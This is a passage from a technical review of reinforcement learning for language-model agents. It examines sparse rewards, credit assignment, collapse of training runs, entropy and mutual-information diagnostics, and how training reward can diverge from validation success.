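The mixed run fits the theory less well. In the theoretical model, mixing all lengths works but takes about five times as long for chains of five. Slow learning should leave accuracy near its starting value, but accuracy on chains of two fell from 35.1% to 12.7% in this run. Motwani and colleagues report that the mixture did not help but do not explain the fall, which a lack of signal alone would not produce.

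Comparing the staged and mixed runs is useful because both cover all five lengths and differ mainly in their order. But shorter chains both succeed more often and spread credit over fewer steps, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered. It also used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so a rare success produces a smaller update than in standard GRPO, which may explain part of the failure on long chains. Finally, the model receives no observations between problems, so the experiment lengthens a chain of reasoning but leaves out the interaction with a changing situation that ALFWorld or WebShop requires.

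Training on short tasks does not always carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned four-step tasks by imitating correct examples, with no reinforcement learning. It completed every four-step test task, a result that held across five training seeds, but it completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when the model was given a correct history, its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in eight-step tasks and 50.4% in 16-step tasks.

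This result may differ from Kim and colleagues' because of the training method or the tasks. In these workflows, the model must handle more and larger files as the task goes on, so longer tasks also differ in content. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the decision rules the same at every length. Transfer from short to long tasks seems most likely when the later steps resemble the earlier ones.

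### Paying reward for fewer sessions

Researchers can also keep the tasks the same and give rewards less often. In *MemBuilder*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to keep notes on long conversations. Each conversation has dozens of sessions. After each one, the model updates its notes, and another model uses them to answer five questions written in advance. The reward is the share of correct answers, reduced if the notes are too long and set to zero if their format is invalid.

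The model first learned by supervised fine-tuning, copying notes written by a stronger model. This raised its accuracy on LoCoMo, a separate test of memory for long conversations, from 68.07% to 81.74%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for every session then raised it to 84.23%.

Shen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with rewards for only a fraction of the sessions, keeping the number of passes through the data the same. Accuracy fell steadily as the fraction shrank. With rewards for one session in eight, accuracy was 80.92%, slightly worse than with no reinforcement learning.

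The 0.82-point gap below supervised fine-tuning is about 16 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, and another training seed could plausibly reverse it. The steady decline is better evidence than the comparison at one eighth, and it shows that less frequent reward removed the whole gain from reinforcement learning.

Diffuse credit is probably not the cause of that decline. In the main method, the program makes eight attempts at each session and compares them only with one another. If the sparser runs kept this arrangement, a session without a reward gave the model no information about the quality of its notes, and no reward was carried over to a later session and divided among several sets of notes. At a reward density of one eighth, about 12,000 of the 96,000 attempts would have earned a task reward. Shen and colleagues held the number of passes fixed, so their experiment cannot show whether infrequent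 reward does any harm beyond reducing the amount of useful data. A longer run with the same number of rewarded attempts would show this.

### Partial credit for a whole reply

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, compared partial credit with all-or-nothing credit. They removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents and asked the model to put them back in the right order. Under partial credit, an answer that uses every paragraph once scores the fraction of paragraphs it puts in the right place. All-or-nothing credit gives 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise.

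The two rules differ most when many paragraphs are missing. A random order of eight paragraphs is fully correct once in 40,320 attempts, so under the strict rule almost every group from a guessing model would have only rewards of 0. Under partial credit, a random order earns 1/8 on average, and fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts would have identical scores.

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage under both rules, so partial credit can help only by making the scores of different attempts more informative, not by directing credit to the right part of the answer. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of the effect of rare success.

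Xiao and colleagues compared the two reward rules on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. The rules gave similar scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the strict rule did much worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. They suggest that rare positive rewards made training unstable. Their training starts with two missing paragraphs, where a random order is right half the time, and this may have given LLaMA enough successes under either rule.

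The design has two weaknesses. RULER is a different task from the one the model trained on, so a lower score does not show that the model failed to learn to reorder paragraphs. Qwen was also sensitive to other changes. When Xiao and colleagues trained it, still with partial credit, on 5,000 documents with a fixed number of missing paragraphs, its RULER score fell from 68.9 to between 64.7 and 65.8. LLaMA's score rose in the same experiment. Presenting the tasks from easy to hard instead of in random order raised Qwen's score by 2.4 points and LLaMA's by 2.1.

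In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied both the reward and the chance of success before training. The model had to produce a particular 14-word film quote. The sparse reward gave credit only for the exact words and penalized long replies. To raise the starting probability, they fine-tuned copies of each model on data in which one example in five was the quote.

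| Probability of producing the quote | Original model, before | Original model, after | Fine-tuned copy, before | Fine-tuned copy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The quote, its length and the reward rule are the same throughout the table, so the credit for a success always covers about the same number of words. The model's starting success rate varies. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the quote when it began at 8%, while the 8-billion-parameter model learned nothing when it began at 0%. The original Qwen2-7B, which began at 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 steps before improving. Rare success alone is therefore enough to stop learning. However, the fine-tuned copies had seen the quote in training, so they may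 differ from the originals in more than their starting probability.

Clay and colleagues then replaced the exact match with a reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's reply into the quote. The original Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. Each reply still received a single score, so the improvement came from distinguishing near misses from complete failures, not from crediting individual words. However, the fine-tuned copy produced the exact quote less often with edit distance than with the sparse reward, probably because a close imitation already earned most of the reward.

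Another experiment made the same comparison on one problem from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a reward only for the right answer, and 92.2% after training with a dense reward. The dense reward came from another model, which gave credit for up to five intermediate results, with larger rewards for later ones.

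This is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but the case was unusually favourable. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, and they knew its full solution when they designed the reward. For most tasks, nobody has such an accurate list of milestones. The milestones may also have helped by marking which parts of the reasoning were right, so the maths comparison separates the two explanations less cleanly than the quote does.

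They also made copies trained to avoid the correct answer. These copies solved the problem 0% of the time under either reward, but their average dense reward still climbed to about 0.6.

### Changing the credit while keeping the reward

Testing diffuse credit on its own requires the opposite design, in which the task and the reward stay the same and only the way of assigning credit changes. Zheng and colleagues' Sudoku study comes close to this. They also trained the model with *evolution strategies*, a method that never assigns credit to individual actions. The program makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy and lets the copies play. It then moves the model towards the noise that scored well:

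θ_new = θ + (α/G) · Σᵢ R̂ᵢεᵢ

Here G is the number of noisy copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, R̂ᵢ is its reward, normalised as in GRPO, and α sets the size of the update. A policy gradient sums one term per action, and under the paper's assumptions its variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies use one noise term for the whole episode, so their variance does not grow in this way. The argument assumes that each action has a weak effect on the outcome.

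Their full method, which gradually reduces the noise during training, reached 89.6%, 62.5% and 53.1% at 5, 10 and 15 cells, compared with 85.4%, 67.7% and 40.6% for GRPO. Its 12.5-point lead at 15 cells is a difference of four puzzles out of 32. Zheng and colleagues take the change in ranking as support for the idea that assigning credit to single actions becomes a disadvantage as tasks grow longer.

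Other results in the same paper weaken this reading. With constant noise, evolution strategies reached 42.7% at 15 cells, about the same as GRPO, so the lead depends on the noise schedule. Both versions of evolution strategies used 32 noisy copies, while GRPO used eight attempts per group. The larger number did not require more computation, because evolution strategies skip the computationally heavy backward pass, but it made a success more likely. At the untrained success rate of 10.4%, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed 97% of the time, compared with 58% for eight. With only eight noisy copies, the constant-noise version finished at about 3%, below the untrained model. The two methods therefore differ in how many successes they are likely to produce as well as in how they assign credit.

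Shen and colleagues came closer to changing only how credit is assigned. Their model writes four kinds of notes after each session: a user profile, dated events, facts and routines. All four share one reward, so standard GRPO would give them the same advantage. The program counted which of the last three kinds the question-answering model retrieved most often and multiplied the update for that kind by a constant. With a constant of 4, accuracy on LoCoMo was 84.04%, compared with 82.82% without the weighting. Larger constants lowered accuracy. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so better credit assignment appears to have added about 1.2 points. The experiment divides credit among four outputs written at the same time and does not test the harder problem of dividing it among fifty actions in sequence.

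A sharper test would match the success rates of short and long tasks before training. Suppose that a 5-action task and a 15-action task both start at 30%. If steps are independent and any mistake fails the task, the model must get 78.6% of steps right in the short task and 92.3% in the long one. A group of eight episodes would then contain no successes 5.8% of the time in both tasks. If the long task still took more episodes to learn, rare success could not explain the difference.

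Macro actions, which combine several steps into one reply, can also shorten a task without changing its success rate. If the model has a 95% chance of filling each Sudoku cell correctly, it solves a 15-cell puzzle 46% of the time whether it fills one cell per reply and takes 15 replies or fills three and takes five. In practice, fewer replies may give the model fewer chances to lose track of the grid, so an experimenter would have to check that the starting success rates match.

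## Collapse in observed training runs and the signals that precede it

An agent can lose what it has learned during training, and researchers usually notice this first in the reward curve. The curve can take several shapes, each with more than one possible explanation.

A reward curve that stays flat near zero may mean that successes are too rare to learn from or that the scoring program is faulty. When reward is zero, Verma (2026) recommends first checking the variance within groups and the code that extracts answers. This advice comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about Verma's own failed and repaired runs. A flat start may also end without intervention, as it did for one model in the film-quote experiment.

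A reward curve that rises and then levels off near the maximum is consistent with mastery. A lower plateau is harder to interpret, because the same average reward can come from groups with mixed outcomes, which still give GRPO a signal, or from groups with uniform outcomes, which do not.

A success rate that rises and then suddenly falls suggests that a few updates damaged the model. One bad batch is weak evidence of this, because a batch of 128 episodes usually covers only 16 tasks. Suppose the true success rate stays at 50%. If all tasks are equally hard, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across batches. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the standard deviation is 12.5 points, and a drop from 50% to 35% can come from task sampling alone.

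A slow decline is consistent with a model drifting away from useful behaviour because the reward no longer produces a strong gradient. A healthy run can also decline slowly if its schedule moves on to harder tasks, and so can the average of several runs. If ten runs each drop suddenly from 60% to zero at different times, their mean falls gradually although no single run did.

### When a fall counts as a collapse

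Researchers agree that collapse is a serious loss of performance, but they use different criteria for it. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looks for a halving of the reward. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsed when its score drops to near zero and fails to recover. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines stability rather than collapse, based on how little the success rate varies towards the end of training. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) uses two rules for stopping a run early and a third for labelling runs in its filtering experiments.

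| Source | Quantity | Threshold | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gui and colleagues, stopping rule | Reward variance | Below 10% of its average over the first 10 iterations | 5 iterations in a row |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues, stopping rule | Validation success rate | Below 1% | 5 checkpoints in a row |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues, filtering experiments | Validation success rate | Below 1% | Once |
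| YSS and colleagues | Reward | Below half its earlier value, within 50 gradient steps | 10 gradient steps in a row |
| Chen and colleagues | Performance score | Near zero | No recovery |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, for stability | Variance of the success rate | Below a preset limit | Final 20% of training steps |

A run that climbs to 60% success, falls to 25% within 20 steps and stays there has collapsed under the halving rule, but not under either of the rules that require a success rate near zero. If the rate hardly changes after the fall, the run counts as stable under the variance criterion. A run that stays at 0% throughout also has no variance, and it meets the 1% rules even though its success rate never rose.

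The halving rule can also miss collapses. A reward that shrinks by less than about 1.4% per step never halves within 50 steps, so the rule misses a slow decline to zero. The rule also depends on what the reward includes. In the search task that YSS and colleagues used, the reward is (F1 + 0.3 × format) / 1.3, where F1 measures overlap with the correct answer and the format score is 1 for a properly laid out reply. A model that keeps the format but gets every answer wrong still earns 0.23. If its F1 was below 0.3 beforehand, losing every correct answer would not halve the reward.

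Step counts are not directly comparable between papers. YSS and colleagues make four updates from each batch of episodes, so their 50 gradient steps cover about 12 batches and their ten steps of persistence cover two or three.

### Collapse on four small tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO on Bandit, Frozen Lake, Sokoban and WebShop in the original *RAGEN* experiments. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options named after professions, such as Teacher and Engineer, which differ in risk and payoff. In Frozen Lake, it must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. A 3-billion-parameter model played WebShop, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model played the other three. Each run lasted 100 to 200 iterations, with at most five replies and ten actions per episode.

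On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both improved early and then collapsed. PPO reached a higher success rate and collapsed later, which Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute to its critic's smoother estimates. GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake, probably because the game's random slips make future reward hard for a critic to predict. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop, because the model already succeeded often there before training.

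A bandit episode is a single choice, so collapse in the bandit runs cannot come from spreading credit over many actions. Frozen Lake and Sokoban episodes are also much shorter than a 50-step household chore. Long horizons may make collapse more likely, but these runs collapsed without them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that early in training on Bandit, the model's replies explored what the professions might imply about risk and reward, while its later replies repeated the same fixed phrases. They call this an *Echo Trap*. The model trains on its own output, so rewards reinforce whichever phrasing happened to accompany success, and that phrasing then fills the next batch. The reasoning also shrank, from 66 tokens to 18 on Bandit and from 307 to 90 on Sokoban over 200 steps. Shorter reasoning does not necessarily indicate failure, because a model that has learned a simple task needs less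 of it.

They then looked for signals that changed before the reward fell. One was the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread, and another was the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, which shows how large a change a batch implies.

| Task | Reward standard deviation (PPO) | Average reward (PPO) | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Falls sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
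| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
| Sokoban | Falls near step 10 | Falls near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

On Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards fell 50 steps before the average did. On Sokoban the two fell together, so the spread could not serve as a warning. On Bandit the spread reached its minimum 50 steps before the reward peaked, so the supposed warning came while the reward was still rising.

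The gradient spikes came too late to warn of collapse. On Frozen Lake the spike coincided with the fall in reward, and on Sokoban it came about 100 steps later. Wang, Wang and colleagues treat a spike as a sign that a collapse has become irreversible, because even small parameter changes can then shift the loss drastically. They expect entropy to decline steadily in a healthy run, as it did for GRPO on Frozen Lake, and associate sudden rises or erratic changes with failure, as in GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban.

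The remedy was to train only on the tasks whose rewards varied most across the 16 attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. The filter helped GRPO less.

One possible reason for this difference is how the algorithms handle a group in which every attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt earns 1 and PPO's critic predicted 0.8. Every token then receives an advantage of 0.2, and the update reinforces what the model already does. GRPO gives these tokens an advantage of zero. Dropping the group therefore removes a reinforcing update from PPO but only the regularisation terms from GRPO.

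StarPO-S, the full stabilised method from Wang, Wang and colleagues, keeps 25% of tasks by default. It also removes the penalty for drifting from the reference copy and lets the probability of a successful token rise further before clipping. The full method delayed collapse and raised final success, but these results do not show how much the filter contributed. The 75% and 50% comparisons are better evidence of what filtering does alone.

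### Why a falling reward spread is ambiguous

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of p, the reward standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.22 when 5% of episodes succeed, 0.46 at 30%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.22 again at 95%. As a run improves from 30% to 95%, the standard deviation rises slightly and then falls by more than half, ending at the same value as in a run that deteriorates from 30% to 5%. A falling standard deviation is therefore expected in successful training.

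With a strict 0/1 reward, the standard deviation of a whole batch depends only on p, the average reward. It therefore cannot fall before the average changes, and plotting it adds no information to the reward curve.

The spread within each group does add information, because the variance of a whole batch is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' success rates. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the batch standard deviation is 0.5 while the spread within every group is zero. A fall in the within-group spread at a constant average reward means tasks are separating into ones the model always solves and ones it never solves.

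The Frozen Lake run fits the mastery reading. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe performance as near-optimal between the fall in spread at step 40 and the collapse at step 90, so the spread probably fell because nearly every attempt succeeded. The collapse is still consistent with their warning, since a model that almost always succeeds produces few reward differences to keep its behavior stable. In a failing run the trainer would change the method, but here it would have been enough to stop at step 40 and keep the model.

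The variance rule in *RAGEN-2* has the same ambiguity. If a model starts by succeeding on 20% of attempts at every task, the reward variance is 0.16, and the rule stops the run when the variance falls below 0.016. This happens when the success rate drops below 1.6% or rises above 98.4%. Plotting the average reward beside the variance shows which of the two has happened.

The standard deviation of rewards is harder to interpret in Sokoban because rewards are not just 0 or 1. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, so the standard deviation also depends on how many moves the model makes in each attempt. Two groups with no successes can therefore have different standard deviations.

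### Reasoning that ignores the task

Reward and entropy can both look healthy while a model's reasoning stops depending on the situation. Entropy measures how much the model's writing varies within one situation. A model might have twenty ways to write that it should plan carefully and push the box towards the target, and its entropy would stay high even if it used them on every Sokoban puzzle regardless of the grid. Wang, Gui and colleagues trace this template collapse to low reward variance.

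They separate the two kinds of variation with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the model's full input, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X), which entropy monitoring tracks, is the variety that remains once the input is known. The *mutual information*, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, I(X; Z) falls towards zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

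Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from episodes already collected during training.

1. Take P inputs from the batch and G reasoning texts written for each.
2. For every text, calculate the probability that the current model would write it after its own input, and after each of the other inputs in the batch.
3. Divide the log-probability under the text's own input by the text's length. This is the *matched* score.
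4. Average the probabilities over all P inputs, take the logarithm and divide by the length again. This is the *marginal* score.
5. Subtract the marginal score from the matched score and average the result over all texts.

If a sentence would be equally likely in any kitchen, its matched and marginal scores are the same and the estimate is zero. A sentence that mentions the three eggs on countertop 2 is much more likely after the observation that listed them, so its estimate is positive.

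A simpler version, *retrieval accuracy*, is the percentage of texts that are more probable given their own input than given any of the other inputs. With 64 inputs, a model that ignores its input would score 1.56%. Another version divides the estimated gap by the spread of marginal scores in the batch, smoothed over time.

The raw estimate also depends on the length of the reasoning, because the gap per token can never exceed log P divided by the number of tokens, where P is the number of inputs. With eight inputs, the limit is 0.021 for a 100-token text and 0.083 for a 25-token text. Reasoning became shorter in all eight environments that Wang, Gui and colleagues examined, so the limit rose during training. Retrieval accuracy has no limit that changes with length.

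In the 3-billion-parameter runs without filtering, the mutual-information measure declined before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. Across runs that varied the entropy bonus, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, and the strength of filtering, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

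A correlation of 0.39 is better than the entropy results but still weak, accounting for about 15% of the variation in the ranks. Their filtering experiments on Sokoban also contain clear exceptions. Filtering by reply length gave the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, but the lowest success rate, 16%, and the run collapsed. One of the variance filters gave the lowest retrieval accuracy, 0.36, and the highest success rate, 45%. Across the 12 different settings compared, the rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and success is about −0.15. Retrieval accuracy and success were both measured at the point where each run performed best, so these results are weak evidence about the decline that follows, but they show that reasoning can depend strongly on the input without being useful.

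### Training only on tasks with varied outcomes

*RAGEN-2* uses a remedy similar to the one in *RAGEN* but lets the number of tasks vary. In each iteration, the program calculates the reward variance of every group, sorts the groups from highest to lowest variance, and keeps groups until they account for 90% of the total. If eight groups have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two make up 90% of the total, so only they enter the update. In the Sokoban experiments, the filter kept 3.2 of eight groups on average, and it kept fewer as rewards became uniform within more groups.

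To test whether variance itself matters, Wang, Gui and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they sorted the groups into quarters by variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. Peak success on Sokoban was 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the highest variance, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two with the lowest. Each model used the same number of groups per step, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Retrieval accuracy fell from 0.95 in the highest quarter to 0.73 in the lowest.

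With PPO, the filter raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. It added only 0.6 points on MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems the model already solved 92.6% of the time. With GRPO, success rose by 9 points on Sokoban and fell by 3 on Frozen Lake.

The size of the gain from filtering is uncertain. In different experiments with the same 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, peak validation scores were 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% without filtering and 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% with it. Every filtered run peaked higher than every unfiltered one, so the direction seems reliable. But a peak score doesn't show whether the run later collapsed, so the collapse labels are better evidence of stability. The unfiltered Sokoban run collapsed, as did runs that filtered by entropy, variation in entropy, total reward or length. Every run that kept the groups with the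 highest reward variance stayed above the 1% line.

The filter needs groups that differ clearly in variance. Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest checking this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the group variances by their mean. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting with GRPO where filtering lowered performance by 5 points. There, all groups had similar variance, so the filter discarded data almost at random. Filtering also lost its advantage when 80% or more of the moves in Frozen Lake were random, because rewards then differed mainly through luck.

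Filtering also cannot help with tasks that the model never solves, because all-fail groups with equal rewards drop out of the update.

### How often runs collapse

A single collapsed run does not show whether collapse is common. Chen and colleagues provide one of the few counts of how often runs collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ten times with Search-R1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. Search-R1 is a 2025 method in which a model writes search queries while it reasons and receives one reward for its final answer.

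| Runs that had collapsed | By step 200 | By step 500 | By step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| M-ASK | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Most of the collapses came after step 200. A researcher who trained Search-R1 once for 200 steps would have had a 90% chance of seeing no collapse. Many ALFWorld and WebShop comparisons stop at 150 iterations. Their iterations may not match these steps exactly, but a short run cannot show that a method would stay stable over a longer one.

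Chen and colleagues developed the other method, M-ASK, in which one model takes turns in five roles: planning, searching, summarising the results, updating a short set of notes, and answering. After every search, the model answers the question again from its notes, and the change in the answer's F1 score becomes the reward for the roles that contributed to that turn.

Chen and colleagues attribute Search-R1's collapses to long episodes combined with a single final reward. Irrelevant search results pile up in the text, and the optimiser has to assign credit across all of it. Search-R1's replies grew to more than 1,000 tokens, while M-ASK's stayed short. The ten-run comparison fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because M-ASK differs from Search-R1 in its rewards, roles, notes and reply length. Chen and colleagues also tested M-ASK without the turn rewards, but reported that version's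 accuracy rather than how many of its runs collapsed.

Ten runs are enough to show that the two methods differ, but too few to show that M-ASK never collapses. A method that collapses in 26% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of no collapses in ten runs.

*T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of a training run can depend on the random seed that sets up the environment. In its plots of existing methods, the success rate drops on some seeds as the gradient norm and the *KL divergence* rise sharply. KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of another version of the model. Because these signals rise as the success rate falls, they are more useful for identifying a collapse than for predicting one. *Turn-PPO* also reports crashed GRPO runs, which a later section covers.

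One explanation for collapse is that the model explores badly, a problem called *hesitation*. Within a reply, it keeps reasoning after its uncertainty has stopped changing. Across replies, it repeats similar, unproductive steps until the episode ends. The extra text makes the credit assigned to each action noisier.

T2PO intervenes while the model plays. It combines entropy and the probabilities of the most likely tokens into one uncertainty score. When the average change in this score over a short window falls below a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model write its action. If a whole reply has almost the same score as the previous one, the program discards the new reply and generates another.

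On WebShop, with a 4-billion-parameter model and three seeds, T2PO's success rate was 81.6% with a spread of 0.4 points, compared with 73.8% and 3.0 points for GiGPO and 68.6% and 4.1 points for GRPO. The small spread suggests that T2PO trains more consistently. The ALFWorld results support this less, because T2PO's spread there was 1.4 points and GRPO's was 0.6, although T2PO's success rate was 13 points higher.

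The evidence that hesitation is the root cause is also indirect. A fixed limit on reasoning length reached 79.2% on WebShop, close to T2PO's result, so much of the benefit may come from shorter replies. T2PO also starts from a copy of the model fine-tuned on its own filtered output. Without that step, its success rate fell to 61.3%, a larger drop than removing either intervention caused.

### Entropy can rise or fall

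Researchers disagree about whether rising or falling entropy signals trouble. Verma reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Its replies became more alike, the rewards within groups stopped differing, and learning stalled. Rewarding good tokens makes them more likely, which lowers entropy, and a model with low entropy tries fewer alternatives. Verma calls this loop entropy collapse.

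YSS and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on maths problems, and Qwen3-4B also on OTT-QA, a search task with up to ten turns. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed, at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600.

They then estimated how each token's update would change entropy:

ΔH ≈ −ηρA [ pₛ log pₛ − Σⱼ pⱼ² log pⱼ + H(pₛ − Σⱼ pⱼ²) ]

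Here pₛ is the probability of the token the model wrote, the sums run over all possible tokens, H is the current entropy, A is the advantage, ρ is the ratio of the token's new and old probabilities, and η is the learning rate. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The term in brackets is about 0.04 if the model wrote the likely token and −0.36 if it wrote the unlikely one. Rewarding the likely token therefore lowers entropy slightly, penalising it raises entropy slightly, and rewarding the unlikely token raises entropy much more.

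YSS and colleagues tested the formula directly by removing the token updates with the largest predicted increases in entropy, and all four combinations stayed stable for the length of the experiment. When they also removed the updates with the largest predicted decreases, both the rise in entropy and the collapse in reward came earlier than with no filter, so removing more updates does not always make training safer. They repeated the search-task experiment with two more seeds, and the results went in the same direction.

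This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from runs deliberately set up to fail. The experiment used limits on the probability ratio that made each model prone to collapse, allowing the ratio to reach 10 instead of the usual 1.2. It shows how one kind of collapse works, but not how often it happens under ordinary settings. Most of the experiment also used maths problems with a single reply.

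The same formula suggests why long tasks could be vulnerable to collapse. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the effects of success and failure on likely tokens roughly cancel when all episodes are equally long. Failed episodes in games such as ALFWorld often run to the step limit and contain more tokens than successful ones, so more tokens would carry negative advantages. Penalising likely tokens raises entropy. YSS and colleagues did not test this explanation.

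The two findings describe different failures. When entropy falls, the model stops trying new things and its performance usually plateaus. When entropy rises rapidly, the model's predictions become incoherent and its performance drops suddenly. Verma encountered both problems. After the search agent's entropy dwindled, Verma added a bonus for high entropy to later versions. They produced incoherent text when the bonus was too large, and their entropy kept falling when it was too small.

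### How much warning a dashboard gives

Verma recommends tracking five measurements during a run, and says most failed runs show signs of trouble in them 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Steady slide from about 0.4 towards 0.05 | Act if it stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps |
| Reward and its standard deviation | Standard deviation falls towards zero | None given |
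| KL divergence from the reference copy | Sudden spike | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | Spikes | Clip at 1.0 |
| Format errors | Rising share of replies that the program cannot read | None given |

Verma describes the limits as starting points that each team should adjust. The advice to set them before a run starts is sensible because it prevents people from reinterpreting a bad signal afterward. The claim about 30 to 100 steps comes from experience with Verma's own runs.

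The published runs only partly support it. On Frozen Lake, reward spread fell 50 steps before the reward collapsed, which is within the range. On Bandit, it fell 50 steps before the peak, and on Sokoban there was no gap. Gradient spikes coincided with the fall in reward on Frozen Lake and followed it on Sokoban. The rises in KL divergence and gradient norm that Wang, Cui and colleagues plotted accompanied the drop in success, and YSS and colleagues describe the rise in entropy as coinciding with the collapse. The mutual-information measure declined before performance did, but it is not one of Verma's five signals.

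A lower limit on entropy would also have missed the four collapses that YSS and colleagues studied, since entropy was rising in all of them. A team that wants to catch both kinds of collapse needs an upper limit as well. The right limits vary between models and tasks. Verma's search agent started with an entropy of 0.188, less than half the 0.4 at which the book's typical decline begins.

That run also shows how late an alarm can be. Verma gives the entropy at the start and end of the 250 steps. If it fell in a straight line, it crossed 0.10 at about step 186, and an alarm set to go off after ten steps below that limit would have done so near step 196, when the model had largely stopped exploring. The damage was gradual, with no sudden break in the reward for the alarm to precede, and Verma notes that the reward might still have looked acceptable.

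The lead times above also come from runs that failed. An alarm is useful only if it doesn't go off in most healthy runs, but the reward spread falls in every run that masters its tasks. To test a warning rule properly, researchers have to choose the rule first and then apply it to new runs, both healthy and failing, as one experiment in a later section does.

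## Training reward against validation success rate

Some of the collapse rules in the last section use the training reward and others use the validation success rate. The two often rise together, but they measure different things, so a run can improve on one while it stalls or gets worse on the other.

### Higher reward without more successes

Under the usual ALFWorld scoring, the training reward is 10p − 0.1m, where p is the share of episodes that succeed and m is the average number of invalid actions per episode.

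Suppose a model initially writes only invalid actions, so each episode runs to the 50-step limit and scores −5. If the model learns to write valid actions but still completes no tasks, its reward rises from −5 to 0 while its success rate stays at 0%. The reward curve would rise by the same amount if a model that makes no invalid actions improved from 0% to 50% success.

Training reward and validation success rate can also move in opposite directions. A model that succeeds 30% of the time with 20 invalid actions per episode earns an average reward of 3 − 2 = 1. If its success rate drops to 25% and its invalid actions drop to five, it earns 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, so its reward doubles while it completes fewer tasks.

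Valid syntax is progress, because a model can't finish a chore without it, but it isn't evidence of skill at the task. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, replayed episodes from a collapsed model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model solved nothing, even though only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for a healthy model of the same size.

Adding step rewards makes it easier for training reward and validation success rate to diverge, because the model can earn step rewards without finishing the task. In experiments on RSPO, a training method covered in a later section, one dense reward rose while the success rate fell.

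Plotting each part of the reward separately avoids this confusion. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose problems in machine-learning projects, with a reward for each tool call as well as one for the final outcome. Its training curve shows only the outcome reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the curve is a training success rate.

### Different tasks, temperatures and checkpoints

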